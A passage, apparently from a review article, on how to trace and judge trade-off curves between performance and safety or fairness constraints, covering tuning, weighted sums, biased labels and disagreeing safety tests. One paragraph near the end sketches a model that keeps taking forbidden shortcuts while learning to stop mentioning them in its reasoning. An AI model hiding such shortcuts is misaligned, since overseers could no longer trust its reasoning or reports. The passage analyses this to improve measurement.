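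That weighting is essential because the measure adds up improvements and leaves out positions where the new model is worse. Suppose the starting model's harm score is always 10, while the new model scores 0 in 95% of answers and 100 in the other 5%. Without weights, the measured improvement is 9.5 out of a possible 10, even though one answer in 20 has become ten times as harmful. If all the weight is on the worst 5%, it is zero. The team reports that its method gives safer answers than Safe RLHF, including on unfamiliar harmful requests, with competitive helpfulness.

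Evidence from simulated robots also suggests that better training can reduce severe harm without a large loss of reward. In *SHAPO* (2026), standard methods and a modified version all lowered average harm, but only the modified version consistently reduced harm in the worst episodes. On a goal-reaching task, it lowered the rate of harm below that of the safest existing method without reducing the reward. No one appears to have measured the full difference in reward between limiting average harm and limiting worst-case harm by training agents to their best under each limit on the same task.

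### Filters on deployed chatbots

A company can also leave the chatbot unchanged and have a separate model check each exchange. This applies the safety rule to each answer instead of to an average, but it blocks some ordinary requests and requires more computing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters for requests and answers, trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The filters increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%.

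The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), had a refusal rate of 0.05% in ordinary use. It runs a light check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more computation. For example, if the first check adds 1% to total computation, the second would add 50% if it read every exchange, and 5% of exchanges reach it, the total added is 1% + 5% × 50% = 3.5%. Anthropic reports that its system needs one fortieth of the computation of a single large filter that reads every exchange. That filter is not the 2025 system, so the 23.7% figure can't simply be divided by 40.

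These refusal rates are far below those on XSTest because most people never ask anything that looks dangerous. A low average can still include a few users whose requests are often refused. If one request in a thousand comes from a virologist and a filter blocks 40% of those requests, the overall refusal rate rises by 0.04 percentage points.

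## How can a trade-off curve be traced without blaming the constraint for a weak method?

Many of the reported losses shrank when someone trained the constrained model better. Researchers can avoid much of the confusion between the effects of the constraint and of poor training by planning the whole comparison before they train anything.

### Decisions to make before training

The plan starts with the primary objective, the measure of the constraint, and the limits on that measure. A lender might choose accuracy as the objective, the larger of the between-group gaps in recall and false positive rate as the measure, and limits of 10, 5, 2 and 1 percentage points.

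A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the results can pick the ones that favour a particular method. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared several ways of training one model to translate English into both French and Chinese. With the same models, a method called MGDA beat two others, PCGrad and GradNorm, when French counted for 90% of the score, but lost to both when the two languages counted equally.

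Stating a limit also makes later changes visible. Anyone can see that a team has relaxed the requirement when it raises a five-point limit to seven. The same relaxation can pass for routine tuning if the team instead lowers a penalty weight from 0.8 to 0.6, as Ramirez and colleagues point out.

### The same effort for every model

The unconstrained baseline needs as much tuning as the constrained models. Suppose accuracy across training settings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 50 settings is about 2.2 points above the mean, and the best of 5 is about 1.2. A team that tries 50 settings for the baseline and 5 for the constrained model will therefore report an accuracy loss of about one point even if the constraint has no effect on accuracy. If it tries 5 for the baseline and 50 for the constrained model, it will miss a real loss of the same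 size.

The choice of settings matters as well as their number. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model, and researchers often try only three values, each ten times the last, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Xin and colleagues simulated nine such searches with different starting values and kept the best result from each. These results varied six to seven times as much as repeated runs of a single setting with different random seeds. Repeating the final run a few times therefore doesn't show how much a result depends on a lucky choice of learning rates.

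The best settings may also change along the curve. For each translation curve, Xin and colleagues tried six learning rates at each of nine balances between the languages, which meant training 54 models. If a researcher tunes the settings at one limit and reuses them at the others, performance may fall as the limit tightens simply because the settings no longer suit the task.

Researchers should choose settings on validation data, then report the chosen models' scores on separate test data. On a dataset of celebrity faces with 40 attributes to predict, Xin and colleagues measured an average error for a plain weighted sum of the 40 losses of 9.23% on test data and 8.73% on validation data. Another method, PCGrad, had a test error of 9.35%. The gap between validation and test error was about four times the gap between the two methods. Published errors for the plain weighted sum on this dataset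 range from 8.71% to 9.99%, and many of them look like validation results.

Both scores for a point on the curve must also come from the same model. Suppose a classifier has 85% accuracy and an eight-point gap halfway through training, and 83% accuracy and a three-point gap at the end. Reporting 85% and three points would describe a model that doesn't exist. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) allowed a different model for each measure in one of its tests. That was a reasonable way to treat all the training methods alike, but it can't produce a trade-off curve.

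A comparison between two methods also needs the same relaxation, the same starting model and the same compute. For classifiers, Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing procedure equalizes the first two. Compute should include the search for settings as well as the final run, because a method that takes seven runs to find a penalty weight has used compute that another method could have used for tuning.

Comparing methods at equal compute can change which one looks better. The special methods that Xin and colleagues tested gave no improvement over the original trade-off curve, and several of them compute a separate update for each task, which slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. A network four times as deep, trained on an ordinary weighted sum, ran at a similar speed and had a better trade-off curve throughout.

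### Weighted sums and hard limits

A researcher can trace the curve by training on a weighted sum of the objective and the constraint at different weights, or by imposing a hard limit and varying it. The two methods can give different results even when training works perfectly, as in the cosine problem described earlier.

Suppose that only three models are possible.

| Model | Task score | Safety score | Weighted sum, with weight w on the task |
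|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | w |

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so A or C beats B at every weight. But a hard limit requiring a safety score of at least 0.3 selects B, because C isn't safe enough and A scores nothing on the task. On a graph, B lies where the curve bends inward, below the straight line from A to C, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects such points.

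A researcher who tried only weighted sums would find that only model A was safe enough, and would report that the requirement reduces the task score by 1.0. With a hard limit, the researcher would find that a single model can meet the requirement with a reduction of 0.6.

A simple Lagrangian method for imposing a hard limit can end up switching between A and C, because at any fixed multiplier it also trains on a weighted sum. In the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues avoided this by damping the changes in the multiplier. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed penalty weights they tried came within a percentage point of that target, but the Lagrangian approach did with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, so it needed much less tuning.

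A model that meets a limit on its training data may still exceed it on new data. The curve should therefore show the constrained quantity as measured on test data rather than the limit set for training.

Researchers can also replace the weighted sum with Chebyshev scalarisation, which measures how far each score falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the larger product. If the ideal is 1 for both scores and the weights are equal, the larger shortfall is 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 1 for C, so this method selects B.

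In practice the formula has had mixed results. In small reinforcement-learning tasks, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that it recovered some of the points that weighted sums missed, but not the whole curve, even with 11 different weightings. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found a smoothed version the most robust choice on curves with deep inward bends. The ideal values are usually unknown in reinforcement learning, so the algorithm has to estimate them during training.

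### Choosing between two models at random

A developer who can use two models may do better than B. Sending 70% of requests to C and 30% to A gives an average task score of 0.7 and an average safety score of 0.3. The requirement then lowers the average task score by 0.3, half as much as with the best single model.

As with the robots' policies, mixing two models reaches every point on the straight line between their results. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that for average losses, mixing fills in the curve's inward bends, so weighted sums can then reach the entire curve.

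If the limit applied to every request instead of to the average, it would rule out the mixture, and B's cost of 0.6 would be correct. Researchers should therefore state whether a curve allows random mixtures.

### Do weighted sums miss much in practice?

Most of the evidence comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks. The tasks share the network's limited capacity, so doing well on one can limit its performance on another.

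Hu and colleagues tested a linear network with very little capacity, just one hidden unit. They trained it to predict three of a robot's torques, using 100,000 random weightings of the three losses. The results clustered around solutions that did well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest. MGDA, which looks for steps that improve all the tasks at once, found a balanced solution that none of the weightings had reached.

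They also showed that, for a network with one hidden unit, weighted sums reach the whole curve if reversing the signs of some tasks' targets can leave no two tasks' best predictions negatively correlated. This becomes unlikely as the number of tasks grows. If the sign of each correlation were a coin flip, the condition would hold half the time with three tasks and once in 64 times with five.

With two tasks, this kind of failure can't occur in this simple network, because reversing one target turns a negative correlation into a positive one and so the condition always holds. The failure also disappears when the network has at least as many hidden units as tasks, because every task can then reach its lowest loss at once. Hu and colleagues analysed only linear networks that were too small for their tasks, with either one hidden unit or one fewer than the number of tasks.

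In larger networks, weighted sums have done much better. Xin and colleagues used the share of French sentences in the training data as the weight, varying it from 10% to 90%. The results of all the special methods they tested, including MGDA, fell on the same curve as these simple mixtures. The special methods are designed to adjust the weights during training, but in most runs the weights hardly moved.

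When Romanian replaced Chinese, with about 610,000 training examples against 41 million for French, the trade-off appeared in the training losses but not in the test results. One mixture, close to 30:70, gave the best test results in both languages. A curve drawn from training losses would have shown a conflict that didn't exist on new text.

Kurin and colleagues went further and gave every task the same weight. With standard protections against overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, equal weights matched the special methods on image tasks and simulated robots. On the face dataset, training with PCGrad took about 35 times as long as training with equal weights and was no more accurate. For a robot learning 50 tasks, equal weights took about 15 hours, while three of the special methods took more than a week. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special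 methods had looked better in earlier papers partly because they reduce overfitting, which can also be done with less computation.

Xin and colleagues disagree that equal weights are enough. On a dataset of street scenes, the loss for labelling objects was about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Most of the best test results came from giving the labelling loss a weight below 0.2.

*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) helps settle the disagreement. Equal weights worked well when the tasks were few or similar, but fell behind when the tasks interfered more with each other. Well-chosen fixed weights still came close to the best specialized method. The table shows average performance relative to training a separate model for each task.

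| Tasks | Equal weights | Chosen fixed weights | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise one digit and redraw another | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Three tasks on street scenes | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

On the molecules, using one network for all 11 properties made performance 136% worse with equal weights but only 54% worse with better weights. At least 82 of those 136 points were therefore due to the method. Sharing a network accounts for at most the remaining 54, since a better method could lower that number further.

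Good weights are hard to find. Gama and Grassi took theirs from runs of the special methods, so someone had to run those methods first. The weights could also be unreliable. On the molecules, one set gave results between about −50% and −95%, depending on the run. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) reports that good weights tend to make the training signals from different tasks similar in size, and uses such patterns to choose weights without an exhaustive search.

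Theoretical arguments differ on whether fixed weights can trace the whole curve for language models. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that weighted sums can reach the whole curve when two rewards each include the same KL penalty. The problem becomes convex when it is written in terms of how often each situation and action occur together, though it isn't convex in the policy's probabilities. The proof assumes that training can reach any policy and solve each weighted problem exactly. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights miss the parts of the curve that bend inward when language models are trained with reinforcement learning, because the relation between a network's parameters and its rewards is far from convex.

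These positions are compatible because a real network can't represent every policy and training rarely finds the exact optimum. A developer who sees a gap in a curve traced with weights can set a hard limit inside the gap and train one more model. If that model lies above the weighted-sum results available at the same limit, the weights missed part of the curve.

### Where to put the points

Evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced points on the trade-off curve. In the harmlessness experiment described earlier, the multipliers that Chittepu and colleagues needed for five evenly spaced limits on harm ranged from 0.07 to 17.37, and four were below 2. A sweep with multipliers of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 would have put four of its five points between the two strictest limits and missed the region where harm could be reduced with little loss in the main objective.

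Jiang and colleagues correct the spacing in stages. They train models at a few weights, measure the distance between neighbouring points on the curve, and estimate what fraction of the way along the curve each weight falls. They then choose new weights to divide the curve into equal lengths, and repeat. In tests that included language-model alignment, this covered the curve more evenly than other methods. The distances depend on the units of the two axes, so the researcher has to choose a sensible scale first.

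Sweeping the limit makes it easier to control the spacing of points along the curve. *Refining fast simulation using machine learning* (2023), a particle-physics paper, trained a network on one loss while holding a second at a chosen level, and traced the curve by changing that level. Measuring the unconstrained model before choosing the limits avoids wasting runs on limits it already meets.

Loosening a limit can't lower the best achievable accuracy. If the finished curve shows lower accuracy at a five-point limit than at a two-point limit, by more than chance would explain, then training at the looser limit fell short. The researcher should either retrain at the looser limit or use the model trained at the stricter limit for both.

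### Cheaper ways to get many points

Training a separate model for every point takes a lot of compute. Four shortcuts produce many points from one or two training runs. Each point is a real model, so it can't lie above the true curve except through measurement error, but with any of the shortcuts it can fall below, which makes the constraint seem to reduce the objective more than it does.

The first is to train a single network that takes the trade-off weight as an input. *You Only Train Once* (Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, 2020) introduced this method, called loss-conditional training. Each training step draws a random weight, gives it to the network with the data, and uses the same weight to calculate the loss. The network learns to behave differently at different weights, so the user can choose any weight after training. *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (Dosovitskiy,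 2020) describes an image compressor that lets users choose between smaller files and better pictures without switching networks.

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, applied the method to fairness. Their network took λ as the extra input, and its loss was the ordinary prediction loss plus λ times a smooth approximation of the gap between groups. Training this single network took about 105 minutes, while training 40 separate networks took about 100 minutes each, or 67 hours in all. They traced 12 curves, one for each of three definitions of fairness on four datasets. To check each curve, they trained two separate networks at randomly chosen values of λ. On two of the 12 curves, both from the Adult income data, a separate network did better than the single one.

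In theory, a single large enough network can match separate models at every weight. A smaller one must share its capacity among all the weights and may also need longer training. *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (2026) compared the two approaches on networks that learn to generate objects in proportion to a reward. With the same compute, the single network's error was 1.4 to 3.4 times that of the separate networks. The paper attributes much of this gap to unfinished training and does not claim that the design itself is limited. Loss-conditional training also usually relies on a weighted sum, so it can miss inward bends in the curve.

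The second shortcut is postprocessing, which moves a finished classifier's thresholds but can't add information that its scores lack. Suppose a very small model can use only one of two features. The first gives 80% accuracy with a large gap between groups, and the second gives 79% with no gap. Ordinary training picks the first feature. If moving thresholds to close the gap reduces accuracy to 72%, the constraint appears to lower accuracy by 8 points, although a model trained on the second feature would lose only 1.

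Postprocessing did well in Cruz and Hardt's experiments on tables of data. Taufiq and colleagues had less success with another version, which they applied to neural networks on tables, images and text. About 35% of its points were below their estimated curve, even after allowing for sampling error. The share was 45% for adversarial training, which penalises a model when a second network can guess a person's group from its output, and 2% for networks trained separately at each weight. A researcher who used only adversarial training would often have overstated how much accuracy is lost to fairness.

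The third shortcut, often called weight interpolation, is to average the parameters of two models, which Lin and colleagues used to reduce the alignment tax. This produces intermediate models without training them, but averaging parameters does not necessarily average behaviour. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. It gives identical answers with a = b = 1 and with a = b = −1, but averaging those parameters gives a = b = 0, so the resulting network always outputs zero. The risk is smaller when both models come from the same starting model and have not moved far apart. Even then, a model trained directly for an intermediate limit may do better than the averaged one.

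The fourth is to save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of one training run. In safety training, early checkpoints may be more capable and later ones safer, so together they form a curve. But an early checkpoint is only partway through training for a stricter target, and a model trained for the intermediate limit could have used the remaining steps to improve at the task. The RLHF experiments described earlier disagree about whether stopping early does as well as training with a KL penalty.

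Checkpoints also mix the effect of the constraint with that of longer training. In the translation experiments, Xin and colleagues tested their models every 5,000 steps and kept the best version. This was often the last one when both languages had plenty of data, but for Romanian, which had much less, choosing an earlier version changed the scores noticeably.

A researcher can check any of these shortcuts by separately training and fully tuning two or three models at limits spread along the curve. If the models land on the curve, the shortcut is probably adequate nearby. If they land above it, the distance is a minimum estimate of the method gap at those limits.

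### A checklist for someone else's curve

1. **Baseline.** How many settings did the researchers try for the unconstrained model, and how many for the constrained ones? More tuning for the baseline makes the constraint look too expensive, and less makes it look too cheap.
2. **Tuning along the curve.** Did they search again at each limit? A steep drop at strict limits may come from settings chosen for loose ones.
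3. **Axes.** Does the curve show the level of the constraint measured on test data? An intended limit or a penalty weight doesn't tell the reader how much violation remained.
4. **Selection.** Did the researchers choose models on validation data and report test results, with both scores from the same model? If they compared many noisy models, the best result probably also owes something to luck.
5. **Comparisons.** Do the methods have the same relaxation, starting model and total compute, including failed runs?
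6. **Type of sweep.** If the researchers varied a weight, are there gaps between the points? A gap may be an inward bend that weighted sums can't reach, or it may come from badly spaced weights.
7. **Mixtures.** Does the curve allow a random choice between models, and would the real application allow it too?
8. **Direction.** Does performance ever get worse as the limit loosens? If so, training failed at the looser limit, or the difference is noise.
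9. **Shortcuts.** If all the points come from one or two training runs, did anyone train separate models to check them?
10. **Other results.** Has anyone published a model that meets the same limit and scores higher on the same test? One such model is enough to show that the curve overstates the cost at that limit, provided the baseline stays the same.

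## Do the axes of the curve measure what matters?

A trade-off curve can mislead even if a team tunes every model equally well, because the measurements on its axes can be wrong. If the labels are biased, a constraint can lower measured accuracy while improving the decisions. If a safety test misses harmful answers, a model can appear to meet a safety limit that it breaks.

### Labels that record past bias

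Suppose a company trains a hiring model on past decisions by managers who turned down many qualified women. A model that accepts those women will match the records less often, so its measured accuracy falls even though it is better at finding qualified people.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea by simulation, since real datasets rarely include the correct labels. They took the COMPAS records of reoffending, treated the labels as correct, then corrupted some of them to the disadvantage of one group. They trained classifiers on the corrupted labels, varying how strongly the training favoured equal selection rates across groups. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones.

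The result depends on the assumption that the rates of true labels don't differ between groups. Wick and colleagues enforced this by choosing a test sample with equal rates. When they kept the unequal rates in the original data, the fairness constraint lowered accuracy, even against the original labels, and raised it only after they had corrupted enough of the training labels.

*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, found the same reversal in a dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. As methods trained on the biased labels became fairer, their accuracy fell on the biased test labels, which is the usual trade-off, but rose on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a researcher with only the biased labels would have picked the wrong method.

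### How a constraint can undo the bias

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) works out when training with a fairness constraint recovers the best possible classifier. For example, suppose there are 600 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. The best possible classifier accepts half of each group, and 80% of the people it accepts are qualified, compared with 20% of those it rejects. In group B, 80 of the 100 people it accepts and 20 of the 100 it rejects are therefore qualified.

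Now suppose a biased reviewer labels half of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. Among the 100 people in group B whom the best classifier would accept, the records show 40 qualified and 60 unqualified. The rule that agrees best with these records therefore rejects everyone in group B.

Equal opportunity, which requires equal recall, rules this out. On the biased records, the best classifier still has 80% recall in both groups, because the reviewer mislabelled the same share of qualified people on each side of its threshold. A rule that rejects all of group B has zero recall there, so it would also have to reject all of group A, which would add far more errors than it removed.

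| Classifier | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the records (rejects all of group B) | 78.75% | 72.5% |
| Most accurate on the records with equal recall | 76.25% | 80.0% |

Measured against the records, the constraint lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, but it raises true accuracy by 7.5 points. As with over-optimised rewards, training optimised a flawed measure, and the constraint limited the damage.

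Let r be the share of people in group B, η the best classifier's error rate, and ν the share of qualified people in group B whom the reviewer mislabels. Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0.

In the example, r = 0.25, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, so the left side is 0.4 and the condition holds. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, the condition holds however many qualified people the reviewer mislabels, short of all of them, because group A's reliable labels outweigh group B's unreliable ones.

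The proof assumes unlimited data, random errors, and a best classifier that accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate for each. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, but only if the most accurate classifier available is already fair and robust. A lender whose groups actually differ in repayment can't rely on either proof.

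The wrong fairness constraint can also rule out the best classifier. On the biased records in the example, the best classifier's false positive rate is 20% in group A but seems to be 40% in group B, so equalized odds would forbid it. If qualified people are missing from the data instead of mislabelled, equalized odds works and demographic parity fails. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity also fails with mislabelling. But the best classifier in the example satisfies demographic parity, because it accepts half of each group. This agrees with what Wick and colleagues found when they equalised selection rates.

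### When the features are worse for one group

A trade-off can arise even if every label is correct. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace it to features that separate qualified from unqualified people less clearly in one group than in the other. In their example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other.

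If each group contains as many qualified as unqualified people, the best pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. These give error rates of 2.3% and 6.7% respectively. Lowering the other group's pass mark to 2 satisfies equal opportunity but lets through more unqualified people, which raises that group's error rate to 9.1%.

Dutta and colleagues then imagine ideal data in which unqualified people average 0 in both groups. With these data, the pass mark of 2 is the most accurate for both groups, so the trade-off disappears. They prove that such ideal data exist for any dataset of this kind, and that there may be more than one set. Because the proof covers every such dataset, it provides no evidence that the ideal data describe the real world in any particular case.

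Their more practical result is that collecting another feature for the disadvantaged group makes its members easier to classify whenever the feature adds information about the label. In their example, a second test on which qualified people score one point higher on average would lower the group's error rate from 6.7% to 5.7% without the constraint, and from 9.1% to 7.3% with it. The constraint would then raise the group's error rate by 1.6 percentage points instead of 2.4. That improvement is real as measured by the labels the institution already uses, though someone has to pay for the second test.

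### Is the trade-off a myth?

Cofone (2025) argues in a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. An employer wants to know who will be a good employee but trains its model on who resembles past hires, and a court wants to know who will reoffend but trains on who was rearrested. If police arrest Black offenders more often than white ones, a perfect predictor of rearrest will overstate how often Black defendants reoffend. A fairness constraint may therefore improve the model's predictions of reoffending even if it worsens its predictions of rearrest.

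Cofone accepts that a trade-off can exist if three conditions hold. The definition of fairness must not include accuracy, the label must closely track what the institution wants to predict, and the label must be unbiased. The last two are useful tests, but the first is wrong. Cofone counts equalized odds as a definition that includes accuracy and so can't conflict with it. But equal error rates can still be high, and in the earlier lottery example, requiring exact equalized odds lowered the lender's accuracy from 78% to 75%.

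Accuracy on a biased label may also matter to the institution. A lender loses the same amount on an unpaid loan whether or not past discrimination left the borrower poorer, so a fall in measured accuracy can cost it money. Cofone gives a similar example, in which equalising approval rates leads to more defaults because the credit data predict repayment well. But an employer gains nothing from predicting whom its managers would have hired unless those people also do the job well, so the same fall in accuracy may cost it nothing.

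We can know that a label is biased without knowing how much to correct for it. Suppose 18% of released defendants in one group and 12% in another are rearrested. Both groups could offend at a rate of 30%, with police catching 60% of offenders in the first and 40% in the second. Or police could catch 60% in both groups, with offending at 30% and 20%. Equalising detention rates would fit the first case but overcorrect in the second, and the rearrest records would be the same in both. The studies Cofone cites put the racial gap in the chance of arrest anywhere from 9% to more than double, a range too wide to settle the size of the correction.

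### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender only learns whether applicants repay if it lends to them, and a court only learns whether defendants reoffend if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Accuracy calculated from approved applicants may be far from accuracy for all applicants.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) examines what can still be established from data with selective labels. Building on the framework of *Algorithm Design* (2026), it describes each decision rule by its error rate in each of two groups and the gap between the groups on a fairness measure. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule improves one of these numbers without worsening another. Separate error rates are more informative than overall accuracy, which can hide a loss that falls on one group.

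Their first method makes no assumption about why some outcomes are missing. Suppose an algorithm recommends rejecting all 100 applicants of a certain type, but loan officers approve 80 of them, of whom 60 repay and 20 default. The worst case for approving everyone is that the other 20 would all have defaulted. Even then, approving everyone would be wrong for 40 applicants, while rejecting everyone would be wrong for 60. Approving everyone therefore has an error rate at least 20 percentage points lower, whatever the missing outcomes are.

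If the officers had approved only 60 applicants, of whom 45 repaid and 15 defaulted, the data would not show whether rejecting everyone or approving everyone leads to fewer errors. Rejecting everyone would be wrong at least 45 times, but approving everyone could be wrong as many as 55 times.

Liu and colleagues apply this reasoning to every type of applicant at once. They fill in each missing outcome with the current algorithm's prediction and prove that this is the hardest case for any rival. If a rival still reduces both groups' error rates without widening the gap in selection rates, they can construct a single rule that does so whatever the missing outcomes are. The rule doesn't use group membership, and the method also gives the guaranteed minimum improvement.

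This result applies to yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured as the share of correct decisions and fairness as equal selection rates. It also requires some observed successes and failures among every type of applicant, so a lender that never approves certain types can't use it.

If no other algorithm is certain to do better, the current one may or may not be on the frontier. Liu and colleagues can calculate the region that contains every frontier consistent with the data. But two points in that region may depend on different guesses about the same missing outcomes, so a curve drawn through the region might not be a possible frontier.

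A single curve requires the stronger assumption that, among applicants with the same recorded features, those approved and those rejected are equally likely to repay a loan. Every type of applicant must also have some chance of approval. Under these assumptions, if 25 of 100 similar applicants received loans and 20 of them repaid, each observed outcome represents four applicants, so an estimated 80 of the 100 would repay.

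If the officers had interviewed the applicants and chosen the most promising, as few as 20 might repay. Approving some applicants at random would make the assumption true, though the lender would have to accept some bad loans. Liu and colleagues developed a statistical test of whether a rule that is both better and fairer exists under this assumption, but they have not yet applied their methods to real data.

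### Limits that hold only in training

One problem with the constraint axis is that a model can meet a limit in training and break it in use. Suppose a lender's model memorises the outcomes of all its training applicants. Recall is then 100% and the false positive rate 0% in both groups, so the model satisfies equalized odds exactly and the constraint has no effect on training. On new applicants, recall might be 80% in one group and 70% in the other. The lender would report that it had achieved fairness without reducing performance, when it had not achieved fairness. Setting the group thresholds on people the model did not train on, as Rodolfa and colleagues did with later cohorts, avoids this mistake.

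If the training sample differs from the population, a fairness constraint can create a new bias. Suppose half of each group is qualified and the features identify them perfectly, but half of the qualified people in group B are missing from the training data. Only a third of group B's training examples are then qualified. If the classifier accepts half of group A, demographic parity requires it to accept half of group B's examples too: all the qualified ones and a quarter of the unqualified. In the full population it will accept 62.5% of group B, so the gap in acceptance rates goes from zero in training to 12.5 percentage points in group B's favour.

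Wick and colleagues saw this overcorrection in their simulations. As they removed more of the disadvantaged group's qualified members from the training data, two standard fairness methods became increasingly unfair to the other group. Accuracy also fell, whether they measured it on biased or unbiased labels. One of the two methods was reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight than others. *How to be fair?* (2024) reports, in contrast, that reweighing does correct for missing people but not for biased labels.

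Wick and colleagues avoided the overcorrection by equalising selection rates on a large unlabelled sample from the wider population, which needs no labels because demographic parity depends only on whom the model selects. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) objected that the method assumes the unlabelled sample is fair, and that it isn't obvious how to collect a fair one.

### Safety tests that disagree

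Whether a language model meets the limit can depend on the choice of safety test. Xie and colleagues, who reduced the loss of reasoning by rephrasing safety data, averaged the results of three tests and reported a fourth, BeaverTails, separately. The table shows the results for their reasoning model, s1.1-7B, before and after ordinary training on three safety datasets, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a related model without reasoning training.

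| Model | Safe answers (average of three tests) | Harmful answers (BeaverTails) |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B before safety training | 38.3% | 55.1% |
| After DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| After STAR-1 | 98.4% | 17.1% |
| After R1-ACT | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.8% | 18.6% |

STAR-1 and R1-ACT produced equally safe models on the first three tests, but on BeaverTails the R1-ACT model gave more than twice as many harmful answers as the STAR-1 model. The R1-ACT model passes and Qwen fails if the limit is at least 95% safe answers on the three tests, but the results are reversed if the limit is at most 20% harmful answers on BeaverTails.

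The choice of test also changes how much safety a model seems to gain for the ability it loses. R1-ACT training lowered average reasoning accuracy by 37 points. It raised the share of safe answers on the three tests by 60 points, but lowered the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails by only 15 points.

BeaverTails has 1,000 questions, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Its questions and its judge both differ from those of the other tests. Xie and colleagues scored the other three tests with the model Llama Guard and checked its results by hand for known false alarms, while another model, beaver-dam-7b, scored BeaverTails. The R1-ACT model may answer some kinds of harmful question, or beaver-dam-7b may flag some of its safe answers. The second explanation is plausible because the harm model from Safe RLHF also flagged many safe answers. Having both judges score the same answers, with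 people checking the disagreements, would show which explanation is right.

The score also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, a model resists 98% of single attempts, but an attacker with 50 attempts succeeds 64% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* finds that AI developers use different judges, attack assumptions and numbers of attempts, and finds no broad safety protocol that they all apply. Safety scores from two companies may therefore not be comparable on the same axis.

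Training can also make a safety measure less reliable. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 30% of its tasks and mentions them in its written reasoning in 20% of tasks. If training penalises the mentions, the model might learn to mention shortcuts in only 5% of tasks while still taking them in 30%. A researcher who counted only the mentions would wrongly report that shortcuts had fallen by three quarters. Researchers can avoid relying on what the model writes about itself by measuring its behaviour directly, for instance by checking whether the finished work solves the task.

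### Losses created by test settings

The settings of an ability test can create a false loss or hide a real one. Xie and colleagues allowed each model up to 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words, for its reasoning and answer combined. The reasoning model s1.1-7B, before any safety training, scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. That was half of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 57.4%, but s1.1-7B scored well above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the other three tests.

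The cap is a likely cause, though the results don't prove it. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches the cap never gives an answer, and a model that answers briefly rarely reaches it. The scores after safety training also suggest that some answers were missing. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, but the model trained on R1-ACT scored 4.3%, which would be unlikely if it had given a valid answer to every question. Some answers may also have been in a form that the grading software could not read, which would lower the score in the same way.

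A cap on answer length can distort the measured effect of safety training on ability, because training can change the length of a model's answers. Suppose two models would each get 80% of questions right with unlimited space. A cap cuts off 30% of the first model's answers and 10% of the second's, and the grader marks unfinished answers wrong. If the unfinished questions are as hard as the rest, the models score 56% and 72%. Safety training that turned the first model into the second would seem to raise ability by 16 points, and the reverse change would seem to lower it by 16 points.

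Leaving out MMLU-Pro changes one of the earlier results. Rephrasing the STAR-1 data recovered a fifth of the lost reasoning accuracy across all four ability tests, but about a third across the other three.

Other settings besides the cap probably affected the scores too. Xie and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 19.2% on MATH-500, a selection of problems from the MATH test, while Niu and colleagues measured the same model at 74.8% on MATH. The difference of about 56 points is larger than any of the safety taxes described earlier. Qwen doesn't produce a long chain of thought that a cap could cut short, so the prompt or the way the software extracted answers is a more likely explanation.

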